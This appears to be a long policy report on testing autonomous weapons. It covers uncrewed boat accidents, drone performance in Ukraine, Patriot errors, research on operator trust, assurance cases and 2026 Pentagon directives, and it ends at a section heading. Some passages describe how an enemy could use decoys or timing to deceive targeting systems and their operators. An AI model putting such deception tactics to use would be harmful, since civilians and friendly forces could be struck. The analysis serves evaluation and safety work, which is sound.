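The first incident came in May, during an exercise with boats that used software from Anduril, an American defence company. More than a dozen boats malfunctioned, and sailors warned of a safety breach and a possible threat to life, according to dev.ua, a Ukrainian news site relaying an American report. The boats rejected commands and automatically idled, and crews spent the night towing them to shore, according to Law in Action's blog post *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?*. The Navy maintained that it had handled the exercise safely, according to the same post.

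On 23 June an uncrewed boat overturned the support boat that was towing it out of a harbour, a Navy spokesperson told DefenseScoop. The uncrewed boat had reportedly received an inadvertent command and accelerated, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1561*. Rescuers pulled the support boat's captain from the water.

In July an uncrewed boat stalled during another test. While officials were trying to fix its software, a second uncrewed boat, from a rival manufacturer, hit its side, vaulted over its deck and crashed back into the water. Reuters obtained videos of the collision and reported it that August. One unnamed person with direct knowledge attributed the June and July accidents to a mixture of software failures and human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' onboard systems and autonomy software from outside suppliers. The Navy and both boat makers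 declined to comment. The Pentagon unit that had bought technology for the tests paused a contract of nearly $20 million with L3Harris, one of the software suppliers. L3Harris said it stood behind the safety of its product.

If the source was right, each company could have tested its own part thoroughly and still missed the fault, because it arose where the parts met. A simulator in which every message arrives on time and in the right form would not have revealed it either. Idling is a sensible fallback for a lone boat with a software fault in open water, but in a group an idle boat is an obstacle that the others need to detect. The June accident happened under tow, which someone planning a simulation of naval combat could easily leave out.

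The trials succeeded in that the Navy learned of these faults before the boats carried weapons into a war, and none of the reports mentions a death. Whether the findings will change the next boats depends partly on who helps plan the tests. In January 2026 the GAO (now the Government Accountability Office) recommended that the Navy consistently include representatives of its fighting units in test planning. The Navy did not agree, but the GAO stood by the recommendation. In another report on the Navy's robotic and autonomous systems, the GAO advised the Navy to plan for iterative development, in which users try early versions and developers keep improving them. Ding's account of past accidents supports both recommendations.

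### Drones in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine has produced far more uses of armed drones than any test programme could, but much of this experience is of little use for judging weapons that choose their own targets. Ukraine's sea drones have effectively neutralised Russia's Black Sea Fleet, as Reuters put it, but people steer most of them by remote control. Their success is good evidence that a cheap boat full of explosives can sink a warship, but it doesn't show that software could safely decide which ship to hit.

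With terminal guidance, an operator flies the drone to the area, marks a target on the video and lets software steer the last stretch. The drone can then continue even if jamming cuts the radio link. It is normally semi-autonomous, like a fire-and-forget missile. The main risk is that the software loses the target behind smoke or a tree and locks onto something else.

A single hit rate for such drones can mislead. Suppose a unit launches 100. Jamming and crashes stop 50 before the operator can mark a target, and 40 of the rest strike something. The unit could accurately report a hit rate of 80% for the guidance or 40% for the drone. If four of the 40 struck a burnt-out truck or a civilian van that the software had confused with the target, neither figure would show it. As with test results, the unit also has to start counting again whenever the enemy changes its jamming or camouflage.

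Combat has also exposed weaknesses in drones that their makers advertised as ready for battle. According to a report relayed by dev.ua, Ukraine's security service found that Anduril's Altius drones crashed and missed their targets. Reuters reported that another Anduril drone, Ghost, had setbacks in Ukraine and that two Altius drones failed in US Air Force tests. In one test an Altius fell about 2.4 kilometres out of control, according to Defence Industry Europe's *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests*. Anduril presented these stories as part of a wave of critical coverage. The company has supplied Ukraine with hundreds of drones since 2022, including around 100 Altius systems in 2023, according to the same article.

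Crashes during development are normal and often useful, so the Air Force failures alone don't show that Altius is a bad design. The reports from Ukraine are more worrying because soldiers were relying on the drone by then. Nobody can calculate a failure rate from either side's case without knowing how many of those drones flew, in what weather and under what jamming.

### What the records leave out

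Armed forces have sometimes been badly wrong about how well a weapon performed in combat. After the 1991 Gulf War, the US military and Raytheon, which made the Patriot missile, claimed it had succeeded up to 80% of the time. The General Accounting Office later found that Patriots had intercepted no more than four of 47 Iraqi Scuds, or 9%.

The evidence was better in 2003. The Defense Science Board judged eight of the nine engagements of ballistic missiles successful, because enough other sensors had observed them, and the ninth probably successful. Central Command officials, quoted in a copy of an NBC story, said that Patriots had downed at least ten of the 17 missiles fired at Kuwait. The counts don't quite agree, but the success rates, close to 100% for the board and 59% for the officials, differ mainly because the board counted only missiles that threatened areas Patriot had orders to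 defend.

Neither rate includes the Tornado or the F/A-18. The board discussed both losses at length and called for changes, but it assessed Patriot's missile defence as "a substantial success" because that judgement concerned only missiles. An armed force that chooses weapons by how many enemy targets they destroyed in combat will not see how many friendly forces or civilians they hit.

Investigations tend to blame the people using the system. The official report on the Vincennes is 153 pages long and, by Ding's count, mentions the captain more than 70 times but never mentions RCA, which built the Aegis system. Ding suggests this is because military officers usually staff these inquiries and prefer not to implicate senior officials who bought the equipment. After the McCain collision, the Navy dismissed the ship's top officers but did not hold accountable the organisations that developed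 the software.

Central Command similarly blamed the loss of the F/A-18 on the operators at two batteries, according to *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (Ricks, 2004). White's father, who had flown in combat in Vietnam, said he did not hold the soldiers responsible. Soldiers did break launch procedures that night, but an inquiry that stops at operator error leaves engineers with nothing to fix, and anyone who later counts technical failures will miss the case.

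Secrecy further limits the evidence. Central Command took over 20 months to release its findings on the F/A-18 and published only a summary. The Defense Science Board's full report on Patriot is classified. The board had access to secret material but wrote that there was often too little data to establish the exact causes. Accidents in which nobody dies are probably investigated less thoroughly.

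The number of uses is often unknown as well. The Patriot case is unusual because the board knew how many sorties the coalition had flown and could say how often failures occurred. Without that number, ten reported failures could come from a very unreliable weapon fired 20 times or a very reliable one fired 100,000 times.

Some failures become public only by luck. On 20 March 2026 an uncrewed boat with a live warhead washed up on a beach in northern Turkey (Yaylali, 2026, *US-made naval drone with active warhead washes up in northern Turkey*). The boat was an American-made AEGIR-W, which can operate fully autonomously or under a person's control. Local people found it, and the authorities had it towed about four kilometres out to sea and blown up. It was the fifth uncontrolled naval drone to reach Turkish shores since September 2025. Yaylali names the manufacturer but doesn't say who operated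 the boat or why it was adrift. If it had sunk or drifted the other way, the public would probably never have heard of it.

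## Studies of how operators trust autonomous systems

The Patriot crew who shot down the Tornado in 2003 had learned to trust their system, and investigators examined that trust only after two airmen had died. Researchers try to measure trust before accidents happen, by asking operators how much they trust a machine and observing how they respond to its advice.

Operators with badly calibrated trust may over-use a machine or leave a good one idle, which researchers call disuse. In 2009 a Turkish Airlines crew kept relying on the autopilot after an instrument failed, and their airliner crashed. Researchers cite the Costa Concordia as an example of disuse because its captain steered by hand instead of using a reliable navigation tool before a wreck that killed 32 people.

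Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice despite other evidence that should raise doubts. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject such advice even when it is better than one's own judgement. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), which compares the US Military Academy with the general public, gives reasons why officers may be especially prone to automation bias: they have to decide quickly, and the average officer may know too little about AI to recognise its risks.

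The same fault can lead an operator to trust a system too little or too much. Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, imagine software that gives an air traffic controller advice on the order of landings that the controller can't understand in time. After a few such cases, the controller may ignore the software altogether or start following its advice without understanding the reasons for it. Designers can't tell from the fault which will happen, so Larwood et al. suggest monitoring operators for unusual patterns of acceptance.

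### What trust depends on

According to the Department of Defense, a trustworthy system should perform well and be safe, secure, reliable and easy to keep in service. People should be able to understand it and take control when something goes wrong, and it should report problems it cannot handle. How much a person trusts the system also depends on their experience, education, training and personality, which the department leaves to military leaders to manage.

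The operator's job determines what testers need to check. If he has to approve each action, they check whether the display shows him enough to decide. If he only supervises, they check whether the system alerts him to trouble and whether he responds in time. They also need to find out what the system does when he is supposed to step in and doesn't.

People watch a machine less closely as it becomes more reliable, so they are least prepared for its errors when those errors are rare.

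### How researchers measure trust

Questionnaires are the cheapest method. Researchers ask operators to rate, for example, how dependable or predictable a system was. But an operator may say he trusts a machine and still check everything it does. The Department of Defense therefore wants testers to use more than surveys when they evaluate people and machines working together.

Researchers can also count how often people accept advice, but a single acceptance rate can be misleading. Suppose a system makes 100 recommendations, of which 90 are right, and an operator accepts 81 of the right ones and nine of the ten wrong ones. His trust seems to match the system's accuracy because he accepted 90 recommendations in total, but he accepted 90% of each kind and so showed no ability to tell them apart. Testers need to report the acceptance rates for right and wrong recommendations separately, so they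 have to know which recommendations were wrong.

Interventions are easy to count too. *Automating Flight Control* reports that DARPA considered borrowing a measure from self-driving cars, the distance travelled between human takeovers. A long flight without an intervention may mean the software worked well or the pilot missed its mistakes. Testers can distinguish the two only if they plant some faults or review the recordings afterwards.

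The same account describes flights in an L-29 jet trainer at the University of Iowa. An AI program generated the control inputs and a safety pilot carried them out, while sensors in the cockpit recorded physiological responses. The researchers also wanted to track where pilots pointed their heads. A pilot who rarely checks what the autonomous system is doing probably trusts it, but may also be tired or busy with the radio.

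Trust also changes during use, so a questionnaire at the end of a trial can miss these changes. Wang (2025) reviewed more than 200 hours of flight-test data on an optionally piloted aircraft, collected from 2021 to 2023, to study how trust rose and fell. Older models had mostly treated trust as fixed.

### What fighter pilots said

Researchers interviewed 131 F-16 pilots and 35 F-22 pilots at operational bases about two future systems. One would automatically steer fighters away from mid-air collisions. The other was an autonomous wingman, an uncrewed aircraft that would fly itself and follow high-level orders from a human flight leader. The pilots read a description of each system and named the biggest barrier to trusting it.

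For the collision system, the pilots worried most about reliability and interference. Fighter pilots often fly close to other aircraft on purpose, such as in mock dogfights or to inspect a damaged aircraft. They didn't want the system to pull them away, and some feared that in close formation it might steer them into another aircraft.

Pilots had broader worries about the wingman. They already had a great deal to do and expected that leading it would add to their work. They also doubted its reliability, its ability to adapt to new situations and the decisions it would make without a person in the cockpit. They still saw advantages, such as sending it against the most dangerous targets.

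The pilots had not flown with either system, so their answers are weak evidence of how much they would rely on either in combat. The answers are more useful for deciding what to test. For example, a programme could fly the collision system in close formation and count how often it intervened when the pilots were in no danger.

Researchers could study trust in the F-16's ground-collision avoidance system among pilots who were already flying with it. The system at first met "fierce resistance from the pilot community", according to *Distrust of Automation* (2021), a set of slides from the Australian Society of Air Safety Investigators. Wright-Patterson AFB's *AFOSR study evaluates trust in autonomous systems* reports that, after entering service, the system was credited with saving its first F-16, over Syria. The slides, which officials cleared for release in 2017, list four saves. They credit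 interviews with pilots, publicity, repeated redesign and a system that let pilots see what it was doing with reducing that resistance.

Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2016) studied the sources of this trust among operational pilots in *Trust of an Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance Technology*. Field research with fighter pilots has found that they want such a system to work reliably without getting in their way, and that familiarity with it and a convincing reason for having it also help build trust. In the later interviews about the two future systems, pilots spoke well of the ground-collision system.

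The saves, the redesigns and the publicity overlapped, so nobody can say how much each contributed to the pilots' growing trust. That trust was probably justified, because the system does one narrow job and the pilots could hear about its successes. The ground also behaves the same way in war as in training, so their experience remained a good guide.

Pilots may be able to judge several machines separately. PsyPost's *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics* describes an experiment in which fighter pilots worked with reliable and unreliable drones. A bad experience with one drone did not lower their trust in the others, though the unreliable one increased their mental workload. Joseph Lyons, one of the researchers, cautioned that the result needs repeating. Judging each drone separately is sensible if one has a faulty sensor, but it would be a mistake if they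 all ran the same flawed software, because the others could then fail in the same way.

### An experiment with good and bad advice

In *Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust*, Scielzo and Lin (2025) tested how people respond when targeting advice is wrong. They put 28 participants, half of them military pilots, in an F-16 simulator. Each flew up to four missions with four autonomous drones against enemy air defences.

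In each mission the drones tracked five objects, each a real target or a decoy. A tablet in the cockpit showed a confidence score for each object, and a score above 80% was a recommendation to attack. The experimenters controlled whether the scores were right. Participants could look at each drone's sensor data before deciding, and afterwards a message showed whether they had been correct.

Participants rated their trust from 1 to 5 as they flew. The ratings averaged 3.82 in the two missions that Scielzo and Lin grouped as good and 2.37 in the two they grouped as bad. In the bad missions, participants followed the advice less often, so they had noticed that something was wrong. But they also identified fewer objects correctly, so they had not fully made up for the errors in the advice. The experiment does not show how much harm the bad advice did, because nobody flew without advice for comparison.

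Scielzo and Lin concluded that early accuracy sets the level of trust for the rest of a mission. They write that one mission began with three good recommendations and ended with two bad ones, and that trust was not significantly different from trust in the mission where all five were good. But their design table lists all five recommendations in the first of these missions as bad. If the table is right, participants trusted a system that was always wrong about as much as one that was always right, and the result does not support the conclusion. The written account fits the other results better, but somebody should repeat the experiment before a programme relies on this finding.

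The study's results also depended on how trust was measured. Ratings made in flight correlated at 0.59 with a questionnaire completed after each mission, so each measure accounted for only about a third of the variation in the other. The questionnaire was significantly related to how often participants followed advice, but the in-flight ratings were not. Heart rate changed when participants learned whether they had been right, but the average difference was less than a tenth of the usual variation. The simulator's metal shell also blocked much of the signal from the wrist sensors.

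Pilots scored higher than the other participants on a questionnaire about their general willingness to trust technology (3.96 versus 3.58). The pilots were also 17 years older on average, and the study can't separate the effects of age and profession, so the result doesn't clearly support the worry about officers. Both researchers worked for CAE, the company that paid for the study, and one of their aims was to validate a trust score from their own earlier research.

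### Better judgement or only more confidence

Designers often add explanations to a display so that operators can judge advice for themselves. An explanation may help an operator see that the software has mistaken a tractor for a tank. It may also make a wrong answer more convincing. Suppose testers give an operator 100 recommendations before and after adding explanations, and count it as a correct decision when he accepts right advice or rejects wrong advice:

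| | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Correct decisions if 20 of 100 recommendations are wrong | Correct decisions if 50 of 100 are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without explanations | 70% | 30% | 70 | 70 |
| With explanations | 90% | 60% | 80 | 65 |

When 20 of the recommendations are wrong, the explanations raise the operator's score from 70 to 80, and testers might well approve their use. But he accepts 12 of the 20 wrong recommendations instead of six. If each of those is an attack on the wrong target, the explanations double the number of high-regret failures. If an enemy's decoys make half the recommendations wrong, the operator does worse with explanations than without them.

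Studies often report that an aid increased trust, but this does not show that people trust the machine more accurately. In *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft*, Smith and Schnell (2026) measured where pilots looked during live combat manoeuvres while autonomous agents appeared to be flying the aircraft and the pilots had other combat tasks to do. A system that helped the pilots divide their attention improved their performance, lowered their workload and raised their trust. Better performance and lower workload are clearly useful, but higher trust is an improvement only if the pilots had trusted the autonomy too little before.

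The DARPA air combat programme that partly paid for this research had mixed aims from the start. Its page, *ACE*, says the programme will "measure, calibrate, increase, and predict" trust. If pilots already trust an agent too much, calibrating their trust means lowering it, not increasing it.

After the interviews about the air-collision system, an expert showed most of the pilots a video of a successful test in which two aircraft passed each other at high speed. The researchers noticed that the pilots' trust rose almost immediately. One success is weak evidence of how often the system fails, so the researchers recommended showing failures as well. They accepted that this might lower trust, which would be an improvement if it made the pilots' trust more accurate.

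Operators probably learn more by working with the machine in unfamiliar situations and making mistakes with it. To check whether this training improves their judgement, testers should then give them new examples of right and wrong advice from the machine. Operators who have learned to recognise trouble will reject more of the wrong advice while still accepting most of the right advice, whereas those who have only become more suspicious will reject more of both. Research on trust in autonomous systems within the armed forces was thin when Krause (2021) reviewed it in *Trusted autonomous systems in defence*, and *What is Human in Judgment?* still describes automation bias in military decision aids as insufficiently tested.

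### When the enemy changes the error rate

Operators base their trust in a system partly on how often it has been right. Suppose an operator sees 200 recommendations in exercises and two are wrong. Then a war begins, and enemy decoys make six of the next 20 wrong. If he judges by the whole record of eight errors in 220 recommendations, he will still think the system is right about 96% of the time, when its current accuracy is nearer 70%.

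An operator would do better to give more weight to the latest results, provided he knows what they are. In Scielzo and Lin's simulator, participants received a message with the truth after every decision. In war, an operator who fires at something 50 kilometres away may not learn that it was a decoy until a week later, if at all. His trust can then stay high because he has no evidence against it.

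An enemy could leave a system alone for its first few weeks and save the best decoys until the operators have stopped checking. The enemy could also try to cause disuse by setting off false alarms every night with cheap drones. Crews may then start to ignore the alarms or switch the system off, leaving them open to an attack with real missiles.

Testers can prepare operators for sudden changes in a system's reliability by changing its error rate without warning during an exercise and measuring how long they take to notice. Operators also need to learn which conditions make the system unreliable, so that a report of new enemy decoys makes them more careful before the system makes its first mistake. But the Department of Defense admits that its methods for testing people and machines together assume that people respond predictably, which may not hold under stress. A crew that notices the change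 within ten minutes in a calm exercise may take much longer in the fourth hour of a real attack.

### Whether a person can catch the machine's errors

Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, argued in a 2018 report that nobody should count on human approval of each attack, which armed forces often promise in response to worries about errors. He told Breaking Defense, in *Why A ‘Human In The Loop’ Can’t Control AI*, that designers "can't rely on the human as much as we'd like to think".

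Danzig's main reason is that the person usually depends on the machine for information. A missile-defence operator sees only a symbol that a computer has drawn from radar data, not the missile itself. If a computer mistakes construction workers carrying pipes for fighters with rocket launchers, its operator may see the wrong label and have no time to check it. Complex software also makes it hard for operators to know when to be suspicious. Tests cannot fully prepare them, because the enemy will try to do something new.

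An operator's approval is a weaker safeguard when he depends on the machine for his information. Suppose the software picks a wrong target once in 100 attacks, and the operator misses one error in ten. If he judges independently, one attack in 1,000 goes wrong. But suppose that in half of the errors the display itself is false and he has no other information. He misses all of those and one in ten of the rest, or 55% of all errors. About one attack in 180 then goes wrong, so his approval cuts the risk by less than half.

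People catch some errors that machines cannot. In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve far more than five. The system could not make that judgement because it detected launches and had no information about American strategy. Scielzo and Lin's participants also followed bad advice less often than good advice, though they could consult the drones' separate sensor data and soon learned of their mistakes.

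Danzig wants safeguards built into the machine because the person may fail, but he does not propose removing the person, so Petrov's case doesn't refute him. The case does suggest that for a human check to be worth having, the operator needs some knowledge that did not come through the same computer, enough time to use it and the authority to refuse. In missile defence the operator may have none of these, and the Department of Defense acknowledges that an operator there may blindly trust the system or refuse to trust it at all.

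A programme can measure how much protection its operators provide. Testers can plant 50 false targets among several hundred real ones in a simulator, give some of the false ones misleading displays, and count how many the operators reject at the speed of a real attack. If the operators approve 45 of the 50, the programme should not describe their approval as a safeguard.

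## How the evidence becomes a decision to field

After simulations, proofs, red-team attacks and trials with crews, a programme may have thousands of pages of results. An official must use them to decide whether troops should get the weapon. An assurance case arranges the results so that the official can see which claim each one supports. Analysts already write assurance cases for weapons that contain explosives.

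### The parts of an assurance case

The argument starts with a claim about the weapon in a stated use. The claim has to be exact enough to check, such as "In open water, the interceptor fires at civilian aircraft on fewer than one patrol in 10,000" rather than "The interceptor is safe." The argument then divides this claim into smaller ones, with reasons why the main claim would follow if they were all true. Each of the smallest claims needs evidence, such as a proof or a set of trials.

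The people presenting the evidence also have to state their doubts about it. Suppose the software ignored every airliner in 3,000 simulated encounters, which supports a claim of fewer than one mistake in 1,000 encounters. Then somebody notices that all the simulated airliners had working transponders. The programme can repeat the encounters with some transponders off, keep the weapon away from airliners, or report the doubt to the official and let him decide.

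Before the 2003 war, testers knew about the Patriot classification fault that contributed to the Tornado's loss. If an assurance case had listed the fault and named the official who had accepted the risk, the fault would have been harder to ignore, but the repair would still have needed funding.

The people who write the case for fielding a weapon usually work for its programme and want officials to approve it, so they may stop looking once they have enough support for a claim. A second team can write an opposing case that explains how the weapon would fail, and the official can read both. This is a kind of red teaming in which the team attacks the argument instead of the weapon.

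### An assurance case for a ship's interceptor

Suppose a navy wants a launcher that detects attack drones and fires small interceptors at them. The crew will switch it on for up to four hours at a time in open water, watch it and stop it if they see a mistake. The main claim is that, used like this, it will protect the ship and keep wrongful engagements below a limit the navy has set. The argument rests on five smaller claims:

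| Claim | Main evidence | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The launcher fires only in the area and hours the captain has set | Exhaustive tests of the cut-off, and a proof that it can lock the launcher | An enemy may supply a false position |
| 2. It hits most of the drones it fires at | 30 live firings, and simulations checked against them | 30 hits in 30 firings support only a failure rate below about one in ten |
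| 3. It ignores friendly and civilian aircraft when nobody is deceiving it | Recorded flight tracks run through the software, and live flights past the ship with transponders off | Air traffic on patrol may differ from the recordings |
| 4. The crew can stop a wrongful shot in time | Simulator trials with planted false targets, at the speed of a real attack | The display may repeat the software's mistake |
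| 5. An enemy cannot make it fire at the wrong aircraft or hold its fire | Red-team attacks from the concept stage on, and computer searches for failures | Nobody can list everything an enemy might try |

The first claim has the best support because the cut-off has few inputs. The fifth has the weakest, since most of its evidence is attacks that failed, and a better attacker might have succeeded. It also affects the other four, because an enemy who can falsify the ship's position or copy an airliner's radar track can invalidate evidence that was sound when the testers collected it.

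Suppose a civilian aircraft comes within range on one patrol in 100. The software mistakes such an aircraft for a drone once in 1,000 encounters, and the crew fail to stop half of these mistakes. The chance of a wrongful shot on any patrol is then:

1/100 × 1/1,000 × 1/2 = 1 in 200,000

Suppose an enemy waits for an airliner and sends a drone in underneath it, and the software confuses the two once in ten attempts. The airliner is within range every time, so the chance of a wrongful shot on each attempt is 1/10 × 1/2, or one in 20. That is 10,000 times the earlier figure, even if every measurement behind that figure was correct.

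An official can't make up for a weak claim by adding evidence to the strong ones. Suppose reviewers are 99% sure of each of the first four claims and 70% sure of the fifth, and that their doubts are independent. They can be about 67% sure that all five are true. Removing every doubt about the first four would raise this only to 70%, while raising their confidence in the fifth to 80% would bring it to about 77%. These percentages are judgements, not measurements, but they show that the programme should spend its next money on the red team.

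### Approval within limits

The official can approve the launcher for the conditions that the evidence covers and widen the approval as the evidence grows. On its first patrols, the launcher might only recommend shots and leave the firing to the crew, while its software records what it would have done about each passing aircraft. If it would have fired at none of 3,000 friendly and civilian aircraft, the navy can claim that it makes this mistake less than once in 1,000 encounters. The navy might then let it fire by itself in open water, and later in coastal waters.

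If most of the 3,000 encounters were with airliners on one ocean route, they provide little evidence about light aircraft near a coast. The navy also has to find out afterwards what each aircraft was.

A year of quiet patrols may make the crew comfortable with the launcher, but it provides no evidence for the fifth claim because no enemy has tried to deceive the launcher. A captain who expects an attack will probably ask for wider approval regardless of the evidence. The navy should therefore write down in advance which results would justify each extension and which would reverse it. For example, one wrongful recommendation might return every launcher to crew approval until engineers found the cause.

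A run-time monitor can enforce limits on area and time, but the crew or another sensor has to check a condition such as "no civilian aircraft nearby", so the claim that it holds also needs evidence.

### Senior review under Directive 3000.09

The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* requires senior officials to approve certain autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. The Under Secretary for Policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The Under Secretary for Research and Engineering joins them for the first, and the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment for the second. At the first review, the officials can still change the concept easily, but they have little evidence about how the weapon behaves.

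Under the directive, a modified weapon may also need a new review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings or targets differ substantially from those of the approved version, or if planners expect different enemy countermeasures. A navy that moved its launcher from the open ocean to a crowded strait might need a new review even if the software had not changed.

The ship's launcher might not need senior review, because the directive exempts weapons that defend a crewed ship or base against sudden or mass attacks, provided an operator supervises them and they fire at objects such as drones and missiles. The launcher would lose this exemption if it could fire unsupervised. Exempt weapons must still pass their tests, and militaries have decades of experience with such defences. But Patriot is also a supervised defence against sudden attacks, so the exemption is not limited to low-risk weapons.

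The directive may also miss software that commands a weapon from outside it. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the definition should cover any software agent that can select and engage targets, whether or not it is inside a munition. Otherwise, reviewers might closely examine a simple missile but never see the program that chose its target.

Outsiders can't tell how strict the reviews are or whether they reject any weapons. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that the department has disclosed little about how it applies the directive or which weapons have gone through the process.

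### Operational tests under Manual 5000.101

DoD Manual 5000.101 comes close to requiring an assurance case. Testers must define the conditions in which a system will operate, collect evidence and develop a rationale for its performance "across the full space". They must also evaluate the consequences of possible errors, so a mistaken shot at a departing drone need not count the same as one at an airliner.

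Contractors often control the information testers need, so the manual tells testers to work with programme managers on contracts that give testers access to training data, models and safety documents. Test plans must include a "model card", which describes what a model can do and where it fails, and a "data card", which records the data's origin and use. The reserved test data, which developers never see, must contain examples unlike those in training, and testers should add to this data over time.

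The manual also covers problems that older equipment didn't have. Training a model twice on the same data can produce two different models, so testers have to plan for that variation. Engineers may compress a model to fit a small processor on a drone, and testers must consider whether the compression has changed how it behaves.

Before fielding a system, programmes must decide what will trigger new tests afterwards. Testers also support monitoring in service, including alarms, automatic disengagement and the ability to restore an earlier version of the software. An official who approved the launcher for open water could use these tools to narrow the approval quickly after a bad result.

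The manual leaves test organisations to define how much testing is adequate. It excludes reinforcement learning, and it also excludes generative AI, the kind of software behind chatbots, until test procedures mature. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation can approve exceptions for the programmes his office oversees.

### The orders of 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year. No updated directive was publicly known by early December, though the Pentagon may have issued one without announcing it.

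The memorandum tells agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but it also requires rigorous testing and calls for standard test methods within 120 days and, if Congress provides the money, a test range for AI. It defines robustness as maintaining a level of performance in varied circumstances, including some the designers did not intend. Few test programmes could show this for a target-recognition system. The memorandum doesn't explain what an agency should do when a weapon is ready to deploy but the evidence of its robustness is incomplete.

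In April the Pentagon had also revised its doctrine on how the armed forces choose targets, without publishing it. Bloomberg reviewed the document, and NDTV carried its report as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The doctrine anticipates systems in which AI starts an action and a person monitors it, and acknowledges that the armed forces may need completely autonomous ones. It also warns against relying too much on AI without human oversight. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a person is always in the loop for critical decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself.

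If commanders switch from systems that advise a person to systems that act unless a person stops them, testers will have to measure how often people stop mistakes in time instead of how often they accept bad advice.

#### Counting delay as a risk

In a memo signed on 28 September, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told officials who approve counter-drone equipment to treat delay as an operational risk. An official who refuses a request must sign an explanation and send it to the task force that coordinates drone defence, according to ExecutiveGov. If an official hasn't answered within 30 days, the person who made the request must notify Hegseth's office. Vincent (2026) reported in *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* that a corrected copy dated 5 November tells officials to record delays and refusals as a "risk of inaction".

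The memo covers passive sensors as well as weapons and does not single out autonomous ones. Under its rules, a service may not repeat a safety review for the same system, configuration and use unless a material change creates a new risk, and officials should issue interim or time-limited approvals when testing shows that the risk is low or manageable. The department's announcement, which The St. Kitts Nevis Observer reposted as *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, adds that the memo doesn't authorise anyone to compromise the safety of the public or troops.

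Counting the harm from delay is reasonable, because sailors can die while a defence that would have saved them awaits approval. But an official must sign a reason for refusing, while neither the announcement nor ExecutiveGov's summary mentions a signed reason for approving. An official who finds the choice evenly balanced will probably approve, since that takes less explaining. The department could correct this by having officials who approve a system list the doubts they accepted, which would take an hour if the programme already had an assurance case.

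Reusing test results saves time, but a jammer that worked well at a desert base may disturb aircraft near a city airport. Reusing the desert results there is safe only if reviewers treat the airport as a material change, even though the drones are the same in both places.

The Department of War Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the Military Services’ Implementation of Joint Interagency Task Force 401* (2026) may provide some evidence on how the services test this equipment. (The Department of Defense has used "Department of War" as a second name since September 2025.) The evaluation began in April, five months before the memo, and examines how far the services have followed the task force's guidance on testing, buying and using counter-drone systems.

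#### Project Agincourt

On 30 September Hegseth created Project Agincourt to prepare a new Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer. Its leaders, Owen West and Max Strasiser, wrote in a letter of 19 October quoted by MeriTalk, "Competitions, exercises and combat performance will determine which systems scale, and which are cut." They added that nobody would declare the new systems ready on paper and that commanders must be able to use them in combat. Vincent (2026) reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that they still planned to have the command working at an initial level by 1 October 2027.

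Combat is the only test against a real enemy, so the leaders have good reason to use its results. But combat records tend to include hits on the enemy and leave out wrongful ones. If the project expands the use of the drones with the most recorded hits, it could favour one that fires at anything vehicle-shaped over one that holds fire when the target's identity is uncertain. To avoid this, units would have to report every launch and what it struck, and an independent group would have to check a sample of the reports.

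The project also changes who does the testing. According to The National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*, the Pentagon's office for unmanned systems will handle developmental testing, while a joint task force will handle operational testing, training and deployment. A Senate bill would create a similar command with its own authority over operational tests. Ding's study of past accidents recommends learning early what users need, and testers who work beside users are likely to do so. But a task force that must deploy a weapon by a set date may be reluctant to fail it, as Millennium Challenge showed with a sponsor on a fixed timetable.

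### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

The AI company Anthropic, which supplies the Pentagon's classified networks, had a dispute with the department in early 2026. The Pentagon wanted suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models, but Anthropic held that its technology was not yet reliable enough for what its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called "fully autonomous weapons", and that people should make the final decision to use force. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, in Arms Control Today, reports that Anthropic rejected contract changes that would have removed safeguards against use in such weapons and in domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon then took what the magazine calls unprecedented coercive actions against the company.

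Neither side's argument answered the other's. A developer may know about failures in its model that a buyer hasn't seen, and a contract is one of the few ways it can act on that knowledge. A commander can't rely on a system that its supplier may restrict, and the June memorandum bars companies from disabling or changing systems that troops depend on without the government's approval. Tests could in principle settle whether a given model is reliable enough for a given weapon, but not whether the supplier or the government should decide. The Pentagon's manual for operational tests also doesn't cover generative AI yet.

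### Testing thoroughly before fielding

People who want thorough testing first can point out that many dangerous faults, like those behind the Tornado's loss, take little effort to find early but do great harm if they are discovered only in war, when every copy of the weapon may share them.

A bad accident can also do harm beyond the deaths it causes. In a letter to Hegseth in June, Senator Gallego (2026) warned that an incident could lead other countries to restrict American access, bases or overflights. He argued that this gives adversaries a reason to manipulate hastily fielded weapons into causing such an incident. An enemy could bring about these restrictions without defeating the launcher, by tricking it into shooting down one airliner belonging to the country that hosts the fleet.

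This position would be wrong if long testing did little to reduce accidents. If weapons with two months of operational testing had the same rate of wrongful engagements per use as similar weapons with two years, the armed forces would have reason to spend less on late testing, particularly if the extra months had mostly found minor faults. Nobody can make this comparison today, because the number of uses is seldom public.

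### Fielding quickly and learning in use

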